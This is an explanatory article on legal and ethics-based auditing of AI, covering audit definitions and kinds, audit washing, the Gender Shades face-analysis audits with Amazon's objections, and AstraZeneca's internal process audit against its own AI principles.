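# Legal and ethical auditing of AI: its promised benefits and its limits

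## What an AI audit is and what it is said to achieve

An AI audit is a structured, independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated norm, such as a law, a metric or a set of ethical principles. The auditor then reports the findings. Regulators, accounting firms, law firms, journalists, academics and campaign groups carry out audits of software that ranks job applicants, recommends videos, assesses defendants or writes text.

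AI auditing borrows from older kinds of auditing. In 1844 the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and a profession of certified accountants developed soon afterwards. Safety auditors later began doing similar work in factories, food plants and airlines. Social scientists also use the word "audit" for a field experiment in which they send out job applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. AI auditors have inherited both the accountant's aim of reassuring people and the experimenter's aim of exposing a wrong, and these aims sometimes conflict.

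Advocates promise that AI audits will bring better governance, economic growth, systems that conform to ethical principles, and clarity about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### The parts of an audit

A widely used definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) describe an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor gathers objective evidence and works out how far the organisation meets the "audit criteria". These criteria are the norm against which the organisation is judged. The current edition (2026) lists laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies among the possible criteria.

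Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to approve or refuse personal loans. The bank is the auditee, and it hires an outside firm that did not help build the model as the auditor. Before testing starts, the two agree on a norm that the approval rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men. The auditor uses last year's records as evidence. That year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the model approved 500 of the men and 380 of the women. The approval rates are 50% and 38%, so the rate for women is 76% of the rate for men. The auditor writes a report with its finding that the model does not meet the norm.

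The norm is needed to interpret the 0.76, and the independent auditor is needed so that the bank does not assess itself. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add a purpose to this list of parts. They count an assessment as an audit only if it has a concrete target, measures that target against explicit expectations, and aims at accountability. Their definition therefore excludes a laboratory study of fairness in a hypothetical model, however careful it is.

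### Kinds of audit

A legal audit checks an organisation against a legal requirement, or is itself required by law. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) defines the subject of an ethics-based audit as what organisations ought to do over and above existing regulation. For example, a bank may have a legal duty not to discriminate by sex, and may also have promised its customers that it will explain every loan refusal in plain language. A legal auditor would check whether the bank meets its legal duty, and an ethics auditor would check whether it keeps its promise, though much of the evidence would be the same.

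Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. A process audit covers documents, roles and procedures but does not test the system. The bank's auditor would read the design papers, ask who signed off the model and check that somebody handles complaints. In a technical audit, the auditor tests the system's outputs or examines its code, data or model. The calculation above is a bias audit, a technical audit that compares results across groups such as sexes or races. A process auditor would probably miss a model that refuses too many women, which a bank can still run even if its paperwork is flawless.

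Mökander and Floridi also classify audits as functionality, code or impact audits. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind decisions, such as why the bank lets an applicant's postcode count. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit traces the effects of the outputs, such as what happened to rejected applicants.

The terms "audit" and "assurance" have no settled meanings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for technical audits and "assurance" for technical and process audits combined, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. More often, "assurance" covers all testing, auditing and certifying of systems so that others can rely on them. The research is also fragmented. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on "system integration audits", counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities.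 Over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role, and about two thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. The reviewers concluded that most of this work resembles ordinary evaluation more than formal auditing.

Writers also disagree about who counts as an internal auditor and who as an external one. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call an audit internal if the organisation's own audit team conducts it and external if independent outsiders do. Birhane and colleagues call auditors external only if they have no contractual tie to the organisation they audit, as is the case for some journalists and university researchers, so they would class the firm that the bank hired as internal. In ordinary business usage that firm is external, but the stricter definition is reasonable because the auditee usually chooses and pays the firm. Auditors without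 a contract are freer, but they struggle to get data and risk retaliation from the company.

Outsiders give the least weight to audits by an organisation's own staff. Verma and colleagues say this is partly because companies rarely share the results. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", and that external auditing is better but needs credible standards.

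An auditor's access to information matters as much as its independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, the auditor has seen enough to rule out any deception that would matter to the result. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

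Certification goes further than an audit, which ends in a finding that the auditee may keep to itself. A certificate is an official document in which a third party attests that an organisation has reached a certain standard. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management systems through which organisations govern their AI, and ISO (2025) has published rules for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against it. If the bank in the example earned this certificate, its customers would learn that it manages AI in an orderly way, but not what its approval rate for women is.

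### Six advantages and four promises

Mökander and Floridi list six ways in which ethics-based auditing can help. Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), states the three ideas behind the list: regular and transparent procedures contribute to good governance, attention to risks at the design stage prevents harm, and an auditor's independence makes the evaluation more objective. The six advantages fit under the four promises, though some could fit under more than one.

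Two of the promised benefits concern governance. Audits can support decisions by showing managers and legislators what a system does, which they need to know before they can judge whether it behaves well. The bank's directors may never have seen the two approval rates side by side until they read the auditor's report. Audits can also balance competing interests. A refused applicant wants to know how the model works, but the bank wants to protect its trade secrets and other customers want privacy. An authorised third party can look inside the system and report on it without revealing sensitive information.

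The argument that audits promote economic growth starts from a more modest benefit: audits can help people learn why a system reached a decision and how to contest it. According to this argument, people who understand a decision and can challenge it come to trust the system, and people and firms adopt systems they trust. Wider use of good systems would then bring economic gains that fear and ignorance otherwise prevent.

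Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would help the buyers, insurers and careful developers of AI systems. A company that wants to buy a system can rely on a shared, independent assessment instead of doing its own investigation, which lowers the cost of buying. An insurer gets the risk data it needs to offer cover. A careful developer can prove its care. At present, they argue, a careless rival can make the same claims at less expense, so the market fails to reward the better product. Farley and Lansang (2025) make a related argument that government-mandated audits could deliver accountability without discouraging innovation.

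The argument that audits build trust, and that trust leads more buyers to adopt AI, rests on empirical claims, any of which could be false. It holds only if buyers are staying away because they distrust the product, rather than because it is too expensive or does little for them. The audit must also deserve the trust it creates, because if lenient auditors pass bad systems, that trust leads to wider use of bad systems.

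Two more of the six advantages fall under ethical alignment, the promise that audits bring systems into line with ethical principles. One is flexibility. Auditors can work with different principles, so a hospital and a bank, or firms in two countries, can each adopt norms that suit their setting. The other, which Mökander and Floridi call relieving human suffering, is the chance to anticipate and prevent harm. A bank that learns of its 0.76 before launch can reweight the training data, choose another model, or correct the model's decisions before they reach applicants.

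The last advantage is that an audit helps to assign responsibility. It leaves documents showing who chose the data, who set the threshold and who approved the launch, so that a board, a regulator or a court can hold those people to account. Much of this is outside the auditor's control, because somebody else has to act on the report. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and examples from journalism, government, civil society, consultancies and law firms, and found that only some led to the accountability that the auditors wanted.

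The promised benefits of AI auditing have been argued for more than they have been tested. Mökander wrote in a 2023 thesis that most research had treated ethics-based auditing as a theoretical proposition, and that empirical work had not yet substantiated its merits and limits. The thesis partly filled this gap with a study of an audit at AstraZeneca, the drug company that funded the research.

### Constraints and audit washing

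Mökander and Floridi list 16 constraints alongside the benefits and sort them into four types. The table gives one constraint of each type, illustrated with the bank unless a real case is available.

| Type of constraint | Example from the list | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Values conflict and require trade-offs | Two definitions of fairness prove incompatible, and somebody has to choose between them |
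| Technical | Tests may not show how a system behaves in the real world | The model does well on last year's records, then a recession changes who applies |
| Economic and social | Audits are vulnerable to adversarial behaviour | Volkswagen installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emission tests |
| Organisational and institutional | Auditors may lack access or information | The bank never recorded applicants' sex, so nobody can calculate the ratio |

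Mökander and Floridi expect further research to ease the technical constraints, but they regard the conceptual ones as logical limits that organisations can only manage. They call the choice among incompatible definitions of fairness "a fundamentally political question".

A poor audit can also do harm by lending credibility to a system that does not deserve it, a practice known as audit washing. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 German Marshall Fund paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, likens the practice to greenwashing. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period Google had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

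Even a severe and independent report may change little. In 2018 Facebook, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, commissioned a civil rights audit of itself. The auditors' 89-page report of July 2020 described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody had the power to make the company adopt the rest. Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent, but say the audit lacked a standard set in advance for what counted as failure, and a consequence for failing.

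An audit can comply with a loosely worded standard without achieving what the standard was meant to achieve. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of software that helps American crime laboratories judge whether a suspect's DNA is part of a crime-scene sample. A published standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these audits. The paper concluded that all five audit reports it examined could count as compliant, yet all fell short of what the standard's developers intended. The developers wanted laboratories to restrict the use of the software wherever tests had shown it to fail, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. The standard's use of verbs such as "address" and "consider" allowed this, because a laboratory can satisfy such wording with little or no testing.

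Five reports are a small sample, and the researchers saw only what the laboratories had made public. The stakes are still high because a federal court has already counted compliance with the standard as a reason to admit this kind of evidence.

Better drafting could clarify a vague norm, but it would not help where people understand the norm and disagree with it. Advocates of ethics-based auditing concede that such an audit is not morally good in itself. It works with any predefined set of principles that is coherent and justifiable, and choosing among such sets is not the auditor's job. Mökander and Floridi want auditors only to reveal whatever values a system contains, not to codify ethics.

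If the bank and its auditor had instead agreed on the norm that the model must not use an applicant's sex as an input, the auditor might well have reported a pass for the same model, with the approval rates still at 50% and 38%. Both reports would be accurate, and each norm has serious defenders. It is therefore unclear what someone who rejects the chosen norm should conclude from a pass.

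## A public test of face analysis software that changed the products

The best-known evidence that an audit can improve an AI system comes from tests of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that three companies' products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. All three products had improved fifteen months after the first test. The companies had not hired the auditors or agreed to the audit, and no law required it, whereas New York City now requires audits of some hiring software.

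### The faces and the products

Developers usually test face analysis software on a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with known answers. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, so a product could misjudge all of them and still score above 95% on it.

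The auditors therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The two auditors and a third annotator labelled the portraits. A dermatologist then decided each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The annotators inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark.

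In April and May 2017 the auditors ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They chose the two American firms for their market share, and Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to do better on faces from their own region. All three companies sold access through an interface that takes a photograph from a customer's program and returns a label. An outsider can test such a product as an ordinary customer, without seeing the code or asking permission. The method has legal risks, because a company may object that the tests break its terms of service or even the US law against computer fraud.

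The table gives the share of portraits in each group to which the product assigned the wrong gender.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

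Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of high quality and the members varied most in skin type. The gap remained, with Microsoft's product misjudging 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one in the other three groups. The auditors did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a woman or a man, that were rare in the companies' training data.

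### The second test

The auditors followed a practice from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they tell the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018.

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, by about 19 at Microsoft and by 30.4 at Face++. Overall error had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the products had become more equal without losing overall accuracy.

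IBM's software still misjudged about 17% of the darker-skinned women, although IBM had measured 3.46% for the same group in its own version of the test. IBM had counted only answers in which the software reported more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. An audit result can therefore depend heavily on a technical choice that few readers of a headline will notice.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misjudged 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and the one from Kairos, a smaller firm, misjudged 22.5%. Neither misjudged any of the lighter-skinned men.

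### Whether publicity caused the improvement

The results for Amazon and Kairos, the two newcomers to the audit, give some support to the idea that the other three companies fixed their products because the auditors had embarrassed them in public. If gender classifiers had been improving at the same pace across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should also have had small gaps by August 2018, but their gaps were similar to those of the other three companies a year earlier.

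Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group, however. Nobody ran the test on their products in 2017, so it is unknown how fast they were improving, and they may have started from a much worse position. The auditors also chose them deliberately rather than at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

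Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not "specifically a response" to the paper. If so, the work began in mid-2017, well before the auditors' letter. IBM released its new version 66 days after that letter, whereas Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. But Puri also said that IBM had set out to address the questions Buolamwini raised, including her benchmark. The audit may have changed the priority or direction of work already under way.

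A company could also have tuned its product to the benchmark without making it better in general. The auditors had not shared the portraits, but their paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble the same set. A third test bears on this possibility because it used new photographs, 20 each of 80 celebrities. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran it in October 2019 on products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no public audit had covered, and reported the results in *Saving Face*. For each of the three tests, the next table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates for gender.

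| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 | October 2019 (new photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | not tested |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | not tested |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested |
| Clarifai | not tested | not tested | 19.1 |

Microsoft's improvement carried over to faces outside the original benchmark, and the company nobody had publicly audited again had by far the largest gap. Amazon's improvements are harder to credit to the audit, because Amazon says it made major ones in November 2018, about two months before *Actionable Auditing* named it. It was already under pressure because the American Civil Liberties Union had reported that year that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Overall, the evidence suggests that public scrutiny sped up repairs the companies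 knew how to make, but it does not isolate the effect of these audits.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon replied to the second study within a day. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, called the study misleading on several grounds in a blog post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's main complaint was that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender or the presence of a beard, and had drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Amazon sold both under the name Rekognition, but they were separate features, and the police used facial recognition. *Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, accused newspapers of the same confusion. Buolamwini replied that companies should check every product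 that analyses faces for bias, and that police could use a gender classifier to narrow a search.

Amazon was right that gender classification and face matching work differently, as *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) also stresses. An error rate of 31.4% for gender does not measure how often a police search will return the wrong person. But later evidence showed that the worry about recognition was reasonable. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Rekognition's own rates remained an open question, because Amazon had said that outsiders could not download the system for this kind of testing.

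Wood also objected that the study did not state a confidence threshold, and said that Amazon advised the police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. IBM's two figures show that thresholds matter, but they protect people only if somebody applies them, and one of Amazon's police customers did not. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, a sheriff's office in Oregon told reporters, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it used the software only for leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini pointed out that software can be wrong even when it reports high confidence.

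Finally, Wood said that the auditors had used an outdated version. Amazon had tested the latest one on 12,000 photographs, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini answered that customers may keep using older versions for a long time, and that Amazon had published too little about its photographs to let anyone check the claim. Amazon was in effect asking the public to accept an internal audit in place of an external one. The half-point gap that the auditors themselves measured nine months later suggests that Amazon's claim about the new version may well have been true.

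### Equal accuracy and the question of use

Amazon and the auditors disagreed about how to measure accuracy, but both treated equal accuracy as worth having. Other critics questioned whether anybody should sell such software to the police at all. About 45 researchers from industry and universities signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling it to them, as reported in Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*.

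Better accuracy does not answer this objection and can strengthen it, because a camera network that reliably recognises dark-skinned people makes them easier to follow. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, asked Congress to halt police adoption until proper regulation was in place. The testimony cited reports that China had used face recognition to profile a minority, and that IBM had given New York police tools to search video footage by skin tone. Fewer errors would make such searches more useful for racial profiling.

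There are serious arguments on the other side. A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so while the police do use face recognition, the groups it misidentifies most have a strong interest in fewer errors. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, thought a ban on all government use would be "cruel in its humanitarian effect", and gave the search for missing children in Delhi as an example of what it would prevent. (Delhi's High Court questioned how well that project worked.)

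In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and three co-authors argued that gender classification can do harm even when it is correct, because it reinforces stereotypes and has no place for people who are neither men nor women. An audit that pushes companies to perfect the task can make the task seem normal. They also noted that IBM tried to fix the problem *Gender Shades* had exposed by building a new dataset of faces from Flickr photographs. The people in the photographs had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. The effort to make the software equally accurate for everyone had created a privacy problem, which most affected the groups underrepresented in the companies' data.

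Raji and colleagues also found that Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed their gaps in gender classification but not in age estimation, where the best and worst groups still differed by about 29 points. They suggested that companies may fix only the tasks that have been publicly audited. This is hard to establish from their data, because the lighter-skinned women in the photographs were on average five years younger than the darker-skinned women, and age may itself affect how hard a face is to judge.

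Some companies also became harder to audit. IBM removed facial recognition from its public interface in September 2019, and Kairos moved its service behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing* appeared. Both steps kept auditors as well as some developers from using flawed products that large customers could still use.

Several bills before American legislatures at the time would have made good audit results a condition for approving face recognition. Raji and colleagues rejected that use of their work, arguing that an audit of this kind can justify stopping a product but never deploying it. Their position follows from the dispute over the norm. When the products failed in 2018, the result was useful both to people who wanted better software and to people who wanted none. Amazon shareholders, for example, cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition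 to the police. A pass would have satisfied only the first group, because people who object to surveillance still object when it works equally well on everyone.

### What the companies did next

The largest changes came in June 2020, during the protests over racism and policing in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress had regulated the technology. Campaigners had been able to cite the audits for two years by then, and Amazon's gap in gender classification had already shrunk to half a point. The timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies more than the error rates did.

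Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features that guessed gender, age and emotion, because customers could use them to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. That reason would apply even to a classifier that made no mistakes. Both companies wrote their restrictions on police use into their terms of service, where they remained in 2025, although Amazon's allows searches for missing people. These are promises by individual sellers, and American police departments have continued to buy face recognition from specialist firms such as Clearview AI.

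## AstraZeneca's audit against its own ethics principles

In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca commissioned an audit in which the auditors read its documents and interviewed its staff but did not test any of its AI systems. Buolamwini and Gebru, by contrast, tested face analysis products from the outside and never saw how the companies built them. AstraZeneca's auditors used ethical principles that the company had written itself as their standard, and their findings went to its managers rather than to the public.

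Companies rarely let outsiders watch such an audit. Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed AstraZeneca's for a year from inside the company and described it in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

### From principles to an audit

AstraZeneca then had more than 76,000 employees and annual revenue of about $26 billion. It used AI to help discover drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by severity. In November 2020 its board published five principles, under which the company's use of data and AI was to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial".

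The company's business areas operate independently, so the board let each of them set up its own AI governance as long as it respected the principles. AstraZeneca supported them with four central measures:

- A compliance document turned each principle into more concrete commitments. Under fairness, for example, the company would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets".
- An online playbook guided staff through developing, testing and deploying AI systems, and summarised the regulations for different uses.
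- A new review board, the AI resolution board, examined high-risk uses, and an internal consultancy advised project teams.
- An independent firm audited the company in the last quarter of 2021.

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and a large professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi signed a non-disclosure agreement and do not name the firm. They call the audit external, although by Birhane and colleagues' stricter definition it was internal.

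The audit had two parts. In the governance review, the auditors asked whether the company's structures and procedures for AI were sound and complete. In the in-depth reviews, they looked at particular projects that developed or used AI. For both, they interviewed decision-makers and reviewed a sample of documents. They did not examine code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some staff. One employee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" and complained that the discussion covered only basic assumptions and the completeness of the paperwork.

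### Researchers inside the company

For 12 months Mökander and Floridi joined weekly meetings, all held online, and read working documents. They watched employees prepare for the audit, answer the auditors' questions and discuss the results. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once, and found new interviewees through earlier ones. They took notes instead of recording the interviews, so the quotations depend on those notes.

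AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. The University of Oxford administered the money, and the researchers say that their work was academically independent. However, *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a companion article with three AstraZeneca employees among its five authors, says that the team helped to guide and coordinate the introduction of AI governance at the company. The difficulties that the researchers report are therefore more credible than their favourable conclusions, since AstraZeneca had little reason to want the difficulties published.

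Mökander and Floridi described the problems a company faces when it undergoes an ethics-based audit. They did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

### What counts as AI

AstraZeneca had to decide which of its systems counted as AI before anyone could check them against the principles. Internal auditors wanted a broad definition so that risks would not go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that it would impose new procedures on methods they had used safely for years. One manager, whose team analysed data on a large scale with standard statistical techniques, said, "We are not doing any AI projects." Mökander and colleagues recall "countless meetings" on the subject.

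The statisticians' objection concerned patient safety as well as convenience. AstraZeneca trains AI systems to detect how patients respond to treatment and to link physical reactions to the risks of particular drugs. Extra procedures could delay a tool that protects patients, so adding them is not always the safer choice.

AstraZeneca eventually stopped trying to define AI. Its playbook instead lists the capabilities that bring a system under its ethics principles, and gives examples. The principles cover an automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. Each system they cover is rated low, medium or high risk, depending on the kind of harm it could do and how far it makes decisions without human judgement.

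These examples help a manager who has one project in mind, but they do not produce a complete list of the company's AI systems. AstraZeneca had no such list, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and select projects for the in-depth reviews. This is a serious weakness because the auditors could not generalize to the projects they did not examine, as they could have done by drawing their own sample from a full list. Managers may have put forward their best-run projects. The study does not suggest that anyone at AstraZeneca did this, but the auditors had no good way to rule it out.

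### What counts as a risk

The risk ratings raised a similar difficulty. In research and development, where many employees work with patients or their data, people usually understood risk as harm to patients. Commercial employees thought of financial and contractual risk. Some employees with long experience of data protection immediately associated "AI ethics" with privacy breaches. Two departments could therefore give the same rating and mean different things by it.

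Mökander and Floridi suggest separating compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with existing laws and regulations, and they would standardise it across the company. Risk assurance involves asking open-ended questions about how a system works, and they would adapt it to each business area.

The companion article, published about five months later, gives different advice. It notes that laws vary between countries and industries, so a multinational cannot always check every department against the same legal standards. It recommends putting every department through the same kind of risk audit instead, with questions open enough to allow for local answers. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because the more an audit adapts to each department, the harder it is for directors to compare the results.

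### Data that only the supplier could see

To check the commitment to inclusive datasets, the auditors asked how project teams had collected, cleaned and processed their training data. This worked for systems AstraZeneca had trained itself, but for systems from outside suppliers, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data the supplier had used. "I have tried to get access to the same data but without success," one employee told the auditors, and referred them to the external partner.

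Mökander and Floridi warn that strict rules for in-house systems and loose ones for suppliers would encourage managers to outsource their riskiest projects. They recommend that companies add ethical criteria to their purchasing procedures and to their contracts with research partners. A company of AstraZeneca's size may be able to insist on such terms, but a small hospital buying software from a large supplier probably could not.

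### What a process audit can verify

An auditor can use interviews and documents to verify that an organisation has procedures for AI, that particular people are responsible for them, and that staff know and follow them. During the audit, parts of AstraZeneca were still unaware of the compliance document, and testing a model would not have revealed this.

A process audit cannot verify what a system does to people. Mökander and Floridi say it is "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects of self-learning systems over time. The limitation also applies to models that never change, because an auditor who only reads documents cannot confirm a model's present error rate. At most, the auditor can repeat a figure that the auditee's own staff measured. The table applies this distinction between process and effects to four of AstraZeneca's commitments.

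| Commitment | What interviews and documents can show | What requires a test or later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Use robust, inclusive datasets | How the team chose and cleaned its data | Whether the model is equally accurate for different groups of patients |
| Make decisions explainable | Whether the team has written an explanation | Whether the explanation matches how the model reaches its results |
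| Have humans oversee the system | Who has the authority to overrule it | How often that person notices a mistake |
| Match governance to risk | Whether a high-risk project went to the review board | Whether projects rated low-risk turned out to be harmless |

Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen, illustrate the difference. In 2020 researchers who had compared the devices' readings with blood samples reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels more often in Black patients than in white ones. A manufacturer could have kept perfect records of its design process without learning of the problem.

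Mökander and Floridi still make a reasonable case for process audits. Companies are more willing to allow them, because auditors need less access to trade secrets. Better procedures can also improve future systems, whereas a test covers only an existing one. They also argue, correctly, that outsiders can make verifiable claims about an AI system without seeing its code or data. That does not strengthen their case here, because *Gender Shades* made such claims by testing outputs, and AstraZeneca's auditors did not test any.

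The accounting firm EY has described a very similar audit of a global biopharmaceutical company that it does not name. According to EY's *Global Responsible AI Framework* (2023), its team interviewed staff, read documents and reviewed projects in forecasting, side-effect tracking and early disease detection. EY's *How a global biopharma became a leader in ethical AI* reports that the client did not always manage the risks of individual projects in line with its own principles. The review persuaded the client that it needed a central inventory of its AI systems and better checks on suppliers. EY sells such reviews and so has an interest in presenting them as successes, but it acknowledges that the auditors can reach an informed judgement only if the people they interview are forthcoming.

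### Easier to audit, or better?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offers a more fundamental criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1999). He traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, which led organisations to increasingly formalise their work and make it auditable. Power argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values, often in ways that harm the organisation. An organisation can therefore become easier to audit without becoming better at its work. For example, if auditors judge a hospital ward by its completed forms, nurses may spend more time on forms and less with patients.

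Auditing has kept growing despite such criticism. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power looks for the reason in the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor reconstruct what happened. Power argues that producing these records also shapes the attitudes of the people who produce them. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power presents this account as an answer to critics of the original book.

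Some of what happened at AstraZeneca fits Power's description. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures for showing that they followed the principles. Mökander and Floridi regard this as one of the audit's benefits, since a fixed date can speed up slow changes. But an organisation that mainly wanted to look good to an auditor would do the same. Several interviewees worried about how much attention the preparations were taking. One sometimes had to remind colleagues that the purpose of the work was "to do the right thing", not to prepare for an audit.

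Mökander and Floridi respond to the worry that audits turn into box-ticking, which is close to Power's, though they do not discuss him. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust, rather than using yes-or-no checklists. The most fruitful discussions were debates between the auditors and the company's own experts about how to measure a particular model's properties, because they had to examine what they meant by fairness or transparency. One of the auditors said that the best information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions". Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics in AI governance is to prompt ethical deliberation and inform design choices, not to decide whether a system is ethical.

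The discussions answer the complaint about checklists well, since it is harder to bluff through a conversation with a well-informed auditor than to tick a box. They answer Power's criticism less well, because the evidence that they were valuable comes from the researchers' impressions and from an auditor whose firm was selling the service. An employee who said that the process had "pushed me to think about my project in different ways" was praising AstraZeneca's in-house ethics team, which the company could have had without an audit. The study does not link any of these discussions to a change in an AI system.

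Open-ended questions also make an audit less useful to outsiders. Two auditors who hold different conversations may reach different findings, and a patient or regulator cannot rely on a private discussion. The study reports no verdict on any project the auditors reviewed. AstraZeneca had also written the principles it was audited against, as frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, and a promise only to "endeavour" to use inclusive data is hard to break. Arguing about what fairness required was probably more useful to the participants than a score, but people outside the company who held a different view of fairness could not take part or learn the outcome.

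### The cost

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of AstraZeneca employees' time, equivalent to three or four people working full time throughout. The company also paid the auditors' fee. Mökander and Floridi call the audit "relatively light-touch", and technical tests would have made it more expensive.

The preparation took more work than the audit. The company needed over six months to formulate its principles and another year to introduce them across the business. About four full-time employees worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If all four did so throughout both years, they did eight years of work, compared with roughly one for the audit. AstraZeneca could easily spare the staff. A company with 50 employees would find it much harder, even if it had fewer projects to review.

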